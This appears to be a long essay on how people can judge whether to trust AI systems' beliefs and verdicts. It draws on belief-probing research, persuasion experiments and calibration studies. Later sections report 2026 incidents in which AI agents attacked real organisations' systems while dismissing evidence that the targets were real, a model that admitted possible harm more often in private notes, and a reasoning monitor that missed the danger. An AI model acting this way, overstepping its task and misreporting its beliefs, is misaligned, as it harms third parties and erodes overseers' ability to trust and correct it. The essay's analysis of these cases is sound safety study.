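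Some philosophers would say that the log would always be empty, because AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers answers that researchers can use a weaker notion, on which a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, whether or not it has a mind. Cao objected at the UC Irvine conference that the program already explains what a computer does. Chalmers could reply that researchers can explain a system both by its algorithm and by its goals and beliefs. He accepts that the algorithmic explanation may predict the system's behaviour better. But it may be too long for people to follow, and it may miss patterns that are easy to state in terms of goals and beliefs.

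### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before researchers call it a belief:

- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the state is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings are consistent with one another, and rephrasing a sentence does not change them.
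- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on the state in deciding what to write.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and no single condition is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that separated true sentences from false ones with more than 80% accuracy on common facts, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had tracked something that matched truth only in sentences without "not".

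More recent probes handle negation better but still lack uniformity. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes also worked on negated sentences. They did much worse on claims that required counting, such as that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, where 0.5 is guessing. One trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was there but in a different direction. The direction also shifted when the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before the sentence. They tested only small models, with two to nine billion weights, but if counting cities moves the truth direction, a probe trained on simple facts may not work on a verdict that weighs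 a fire, a profit and a changed word.

The evidence for coherence is better. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used probes to estimate how probable 12 models took various claims to be, alone and given other claims. The estimates were rarely exactly coherent, but small adjustments would usually have made them so. The median adjustment ranged from 0.015 to 0.062 across the three subjects tested.

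Dies and colleagues also measured how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other views. A model might be as confident that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define a belief's stability as:

stability = (number of claims that leave the belief standing) / (number of claims tried)

The researchers tried every other claim that the model did not reject. The typical model's average was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for medical facts. The researchers then repeatedly challenged the models in conversation. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more on average than more stable beliefs that had started out equally strong. If the historian's system gives two claims a probability of 90%, it may therefore abandon one much more readily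 than the other when faced with a weak objection, and she cannot tell from the probability which one.

Researchers test for use by altering the state and checking whether the answers change as they should. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted a model's activity along the truth direction, from true towards false, while asking it whether a statement was true. The test is harder for beliefs in general, because a belief's effect depends on what else the system is trying to do. True beliefs help both honest and deceptive systems, but the two write different things. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four conditions to states that represent emotions and finds the strongest support for use. Altering those states changes how often models flatter users or resort to blackmail. Accuracy has no direct counterpart for these states, because there is no set of correct answers for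 what a model should feel.

Researchers can also look for beliefs without examining the network's internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses to 16 different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Several set the same threshold in different ways. For example, a model should act only above a probability of about 33% if it is given that threshold directly, if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or if it is offered a bet at odds of two to one.

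Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, their predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The probabilities that capable models stated also matched the inferred belief fairly well. This gives the historian some reason to think that when a leading model says 40%, it would also bet and advise as if it believed 40%. But the 40% could still be wrong, and the model may hold that belief only in that conversation, because the models' beliefs changed as they wrote out their reasoning.

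### What the states are about

Interpretability researchers attach labels such as "Texas" or "true" to internal states, and something has to make those labels correct. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) introduces the problem with Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch her data pass through it. This does not answer her question, because with other training examples the same initial program could have ended up rating people's politics or picking out their favourite films.

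Cappelen and Dever's answer is a form of externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on its connections to the outside world. Philosophers developed externalism for human language and thought, and Cappelen and Dever argue that existing versions rely too much on features peculiar to humans. They propose more abstract versions that can also apply to AI. On this approach, "550" is about credit risk because of the system's causal history, which includes training on millions of old credit cases.

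If they are right, nobody can learn what a network's states are about from its weights alone. The history may also allow more than one answer. Lucie's system learned to match the scores that human assessors gave, so "550" might mean that she is a bad risk, or only that an assessor would have called her one. Those two meanings differ wherever the assessors were prejudiced. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges a similar doubt about truth directions, which probably capture a mixture of what is true and what people widely believe.

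The same doubt would affect a probe for forgeries. Researchers would have to take its labels from historians, so a direction for "this letter is forged" and one for "historians would call this letter forged" would fit the examples equally well. The two directions would differ only on letters that historians had misjudged, which are the cases where a historian would most want a second opinion.

### Shared concepts

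A network can share people's concepts only if it has concepts at all, rather than separate habits for separate words. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in each language. Chalmers mentions older work in which a model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, so models don't automatically share features across languages.

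Psychologists study how people group things by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Researchers can run the same test on a network by finding which picture's point lies furthest from the other two. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) and found that larger image networks agreed with people hardly any better than smaller ones. The training data and the training task made more difference.

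In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues found that image networks do not capture all the levels at which people sort things, from fine distinctions between similar objects to very broad categories. They trained a model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, used it to label many more pictures, and adjusted several networks to fit those labels. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements more closely on other similarity tasks and performed better on unfamiliar images. Developers can therefore bring a network's groupings closer to people's, at least for pictures, where people's choices are easy to collect. Historians' judgements about which of three doubtful letters is the odd one out would take much longer to collect.

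Networks may also grow more alike without anyone adjusting them. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks improve, they come to represent things in similar ways, even when trained on different kinds of data, because the data all come from the same world. Huh's team measured how often an item's nearest neighbours in one network were also its nearest neighbours in another. Better language models matched image networks more closely, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. The team left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

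Studies of arithmetic provide some support for the hypothesis. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models place numbers along a helix, a circle drawn out like a spring, and they propose that the models add by a clock method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images. Dies and colleagues also found only weak agreement between models on which beliefs are unusually fragile, and some of it may come from using the same questions and probes for every model.

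Other results count against it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings had led networks to learn different circuits for the same clock addition. The paper argues that all the circuits carry out one abstract algorithm, so whether the networks converged depends partly on the level of detail at which they are compared. In the orbit experiments, a single setting determined whether a network's internal activity resembled Kepler's approach or Newton's, and the two are plainly different at that level of detail.

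Even if networks did converge, they might not become more like people. In *The Grounding Gap*, larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. Similar groupings also don't guarantee shared standards. Two historians could sort a box of letters into the same piles and still disagree about how suspicious a burned original should make them.

### How much researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method does not explain how the network moves information between words, so it missed a crucial step in how the model finds the opposite of "small". The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was a lightweight one that Anthropic released in October 2024, and most of the examples here were single sentences. A leading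 model of late 2026 might write pages of reasoning before giving a verdict on the letter.

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. It says this kind of tracing gives up some rigour to reach the largest models, and suggests that a rigorous understanding of small models may reveal patterns that recur in larger ones. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects that a terabyte-sized model may have no short explanation. If so, any summary short enough for the historian to use would leave out something that might determine the model's answer about an unusual letter.

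In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described researchers as still trying to see what goes on inside their models. It also reported on the investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. Investigators could read one agent's reasoning, in which it recognised that the attack was outside its task and decided to continue because other agents were doing it. The investigators had so much evidence that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

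### Mechanisms and mistakes

Even if researchers completely explained how the system reached its verdict on the letter, someone would still have to judge whether the verdict was good, because knowing how a system produces an answer does not establish what it ought to say. This is easy to overlook in arithmetic, since everyone already knows the standard.

*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) discusses a small network for adding five-digit numbers that researchers had already explained in detail. It usually gave the right answer but failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a 1 has to be carried through four columns that each add up to 9. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found a related weakness in language models, which use only the next digit of each number to predict a carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on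 whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. A model that writes the answer from the left and checks only the tens can therefore get the hundreds digit wrong. This shortcut works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails when there are more.

These findings explain why the networks give the answers they do, but they are not what makes an answer wrong. Described only as a mechanism, the five-digit network perfectly computes a function slightly different from addition. We call it a faulty adder because we know what 77778 + 22222 is and that its builders wanted it to add. Nanda and colleagues relied on the same kind of knowledge when they found that removing 95% of the frequencies improved their network.

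Suppose researchers found that the historian's system takes twenty points off the probability of any story that involves a fire. One historian might call this a fault because archives do burn, while another might defend it because dealers report more fires than actually happened. Fire records could help settle whether dealers exaggerate, but nothing in the network could. It would be even harder to settle whether a copy with one altered word should count as genuine, because the historians would be disagreeing about the standard itself.

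Some discoveries would take very little judgement to assess. Nobody would defend a verdict that depended on the dealer's surname, or on an opinion the historian had mentioned in an earlier message. She could find such influences by varying the description of the letter, but only if she thought of them first. Researchers who could trace how the system reached its verdict might find one that nobody had thought of.

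They might also show her whether the system handles the daughter's copy by the same steps as the fifty ordinary letters. If it does not, its success with those letters gives her little reason to lower her 70%. If it does, she has some reason to expect the same quality of judgement, but no guarantee, because the five-digit network also used its ordinary method on 77778 + 22222.

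## How people extend trust, and what happens in use

Hardly anyone who uses an AI system first studies its internal activity or tests it on hundreds of cases. Most people read an answer and decide how far to believe it from the impression it makes. Several experiments have measured how well these impressions predict whether an answer is correct.

### What people go by

For a 2025 report by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet about two thirds of those who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Baier's shoppers also relied on a shop they no longer trusted, but they may have had no choice, whereas an employee can usually check at least some of the AI's output.

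In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries short pitches for pairs of AI products. One pair, for example, included a product that listened for signs of dementia in a person's speech and another that judged skin conditions from a photograph. People chose the product they would trust more and could explain their choice. The products were fictional, so people could not judge them by past performance. One woman expected a product to be accurate because it would use data she gave it, though she disliked giving up the data. The wording of the pitch also influenced some people. The survey, from late 2023, did not measure how common each reason was, but it suggests that people can form an opinion from a paragraph of description.

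### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model that is right three times out of four could write "75% sure" after every answer. It would be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, but a user would still not know which answers to doubt. To show which answers are more doubtful, the model would have to express more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's own confidence. They measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users do not normally see. Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On the multiple-choice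 questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People reading its usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
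| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

A reader who simply sorted answers into right and wrong, and was correct 60% of the time, would also score about 0.6. Under Iizuka's formula, if the source is right 60% of the time, 69% of the claims such a reader accepts will be true. For a reader who sorts correctly 90% of the time, the figure is 93%.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's estimates became noticeably more accurate when explanations began with "I am not sure" or "I am sure" to match the model's actual confidence. People had already been willing to discount doubtful answers, but they could tell little from the usual explanations about which answers were doubtful.

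These participants mostly lacked expert knowledge of the subjects, and the models are old. The historian would probably do better on letters. But the remedy is limited, because a model's wording can convey only the information in its own confidence. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence typically scores between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its errors to 5%.

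### Out-arguing the debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They did not learn which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the proposals, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

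The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something non-political did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. Eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed did. It normally wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. In a separate experiment, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

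Most of the change in opinion was temporary. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

People rarely sit down to debate a chatbot, so *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

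Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. Both points are more reassuring about elections than about the historian, who asks her system for an opinion and its reasons. Nobody has told the system to persuade her, but her conversation about the letter resembles the single open discussion more than the eight weeks of passing remarks.

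### Reasonableness as evidence

When a colleague gives sensible-sounding reasons for doubting a letter, the historian takes this as a sign that he weighs evidence much as she does. This inference is weaker for a system that can make almost any case sound sensible. AIhub (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots swayed voters towards whichever candidate the researchers had assigned. If a system can argue well for both candidates, its eloquence is not evidence of which one deserves to win.

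Suppose that when the system defends a verdict, the historian finds its case reasonable 90% of the time if the verdict is right and 80% if it is wrong. Finding the case against the dealer reasonable then divides the odds that his story is true by only 1.125, which should lower her probability from 70% to about 67%. She can estimate her own figures using old letters whose history she has since learned, by asking the system for the best case for each letter and, in a separate conversation, the best case against it.

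If nobody has assigned the system a side, the side it chooses may still give her some evidence, however well or badly it writes. But she goes wrong if she discounts the verdict and then lets the prose persuade her, because the system could probably describe the letter so that she saw either a careful daughter preserving her father's words or a dealer with a ready answer for everything.

People don't treat a barrister's fluency as proof of his client's innocence, because they know he would have spoken as fluently for the other side. They seem able to make a similar allowance for an AI if they know it has been instructed to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the chat that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion on all 60 issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or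 more on each. A label alone had little effect. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports a similar result from a study of 1,601 Americans. Their support for a policy rose by nearly 10 points after they read an AI-written argument, whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

I think people are right to respond more to the instructions than to the label. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument is little help in judging whether it is good, but an instruction to argue for one side is a defeater for taking its conclusion on trust. The historian's difficulty is that no card would list a tendency the system acquired in training, such as agreeing with its user.

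### Persuasion by facts

If an AI changes minds by giving people accurate information, its success may be a good sign. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, someone who changes her mind after hearing thirty relevant facts has responded as a reasonable person should.

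Some of the evidence supports this reply. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes the psychologist David Rand, a senior author of two large studies, as saying that chatbots barred from using facts were far less persuasive and that most of the claims his team checked were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when they limited the length and speed of its replies. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders.

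But the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. That comparison covers just 13 groups, so the difference between the two figures is not strong evidence by itself. More worryingly, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. Smithsonian magazine reports that in an earlier study, the chatbots that offered the most information also made the most false claims. Rand's team found more inaccurate claims from chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates.

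So people do respond to apparent evidence, as Simon's distinction requires, but in a 14-minute chat they could not check it well enough to tell true claims from false ones. In ordinary life, it is sensible to be impressed by someone who knows many facts, because collecting them takes work and there are usually few to support a weak case. But a language model can produce thirty claims for a weak case as quickly as for a strong one. A researcher quoted by AIhub adds that even accurate claims can mislead by what they omit.

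The historian has time to check the three or four claims that matter most and to ask in a separate conversation what the argument left out. If the case against the dealer holds up, she has a reason to accept it that does not depend on how it sounded.

### Signs that the world was real

Four accidents in 2026 show how AI systems handled evidence about their own situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines these cases, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected to the internet.

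Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, came across many signs that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic later showed these signs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be likely products of real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. It described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the matter in the rest. The 79% and 1% figures are not quite comparable, since Anthropic asked the copies directly and the original model only volunteered remarks. But Anthropic also re-ran the model from many points in the record and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might up to about 88% of the time early in the run, but almost never for much of the second half.

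The model's theory that it was in a simulation was too convenient, like the dealer's story, and could explain away any evidence. When real security companies reacted to what the model had done, it treated them as scripted characters, and it took the large number of real websites as a sign of "a very elaborate" simulation.

The model's stated beliefs also changed for poor reasons. At one point it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead, although it had received no new information. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Its actions did not follow its statements either. In one test, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to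 88%, but the model carried on in about 45% of replays either way. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities fitted their decisions fairly well, but that result evidently does not extend to a model in the middle of a long task.

The other models made different mistakes:

- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was on a complete replica, and stopped once it realised its error. In most of Anthropic's replays, it did not stop.
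- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it because the fictional target had the same name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 considered in only 1% of its reasoning that it might be attacking an uninvolved party, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

The models' mistakes are partly excusable. The people in charge had told them that the exercise was a simulation, and it is usually reasonable to believe what one is told until there is reason to doubt it. As Anthropic noted in its first account of the incidents, in July, such exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. This explains the first few mistakes better than the later ones, because the reasons for doubt kept accumulating. People also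 defend a course of action more stubbornly once they have begun it, and nobody gave human experts the same exercise for comparison.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and its newer models did better in a simulated version of the worst incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company also withdrew its July conclusion that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, because it had inferred this from what Claude said it believed. Some of its new monitoring software, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested it on the record of the worst incident. It judged from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

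The historian should conclude from this that a system may be able to weigh each piece of evidence soundly and still judge the whole badly once it has taken a position. If she has spent an afternoon with it building a case against the letter, its final verdict may depend more on that discussion than on the letter. She can do what Anthropic did and present each oddity to the system in a new conversation that contains none of the earlier argument.

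### What the company's evidence could establish

An ordinary user cannot replay a model's reasoning hundreds of times, so she depends on others to do it and report what they find. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that pervades their behaviour and that its tests missed. Misalignment means aims or behaviour at odds with what the developers intended. The evidence comes partly from experience with earlier models and partly from tests of the current ones.

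In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

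Their last point matters most. If the tests would probably have come out the same way whether the risk was low or high, good results are weak evidence that it was low. METR's reassurance also concerns capability, which Carlsmith separated from disposition. It will stop holding as models improve, and it gives the historian no reason to think that her system weighs evidence well, since a system that can't cause a catastrophe may still be a poor judge of letters.

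The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents with much wider access, including to employees, who may share confidential information.

### Checks that institutions could make

In the Google DeepMind and Google Research paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose making checks of this kind a regular part of how people share knowledge. They focus on AI systems that pursue knowledge without constant supervision and change what people know, for instance by running experiments, reporting news or deciding what stays visible in an archive. They ask what would make it reasonable to trust such systems, and leave aside whether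 the systems have justified beliefs.

They answer that the system should demonstrate its competence, make falsifiable claims, and behave as a conscientious inquirer would. They also want technical standards and forms of governance, including records of where information came from. Finally, they propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience, since they fear that people who hand their thinking to AI will lose the skill to do it themselves.

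Each of these would help the historian with something she does badly alone. She has only a handful of family copies whose originals turned up later, while a group of archives might have several hundred, enough to measure how much more often a system calls false stories "too convenient" than true ones. A provenance record might show that every account of the bridge goes back to one guidebook. And if historians stop judging letters for themselves, no one will be able to grade the systems, so preserving that skill is in everyone's interest, but one person can hardly do it alone.

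It can be rational for her to rely on such checks, as patients rely on drug regulators without having read the trials. She can then properly place her trust in the people who run the checks, who are answerable even if the critics are right that no AI system is. Some of the doubt about the system then applies to the institution that checks it. She needs reason to think that the institution had access to what it judged, tested cases like hers, and would have reported a bad result.

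METR's review does well on the last of these. She has more reason to believe a reviewer who says the evidence is adequate if he sometimes says it is inadequate. The review does less well on access, and a company's own assurances do worse. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, not evidence of misaligned goals, and later went back on the letter. Google also builds AI systems, so its researchers' proposal would be more credible if someone else ran the checks.

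Testing the system on cases like hers is the hardest condition to meet. An institution can measure how well a system does on several hundred copies whose originals survived, and she would be wise to trust that figure over her own impression. But she would still have to judge whether the daughter's copy was enough like the ones in the test.
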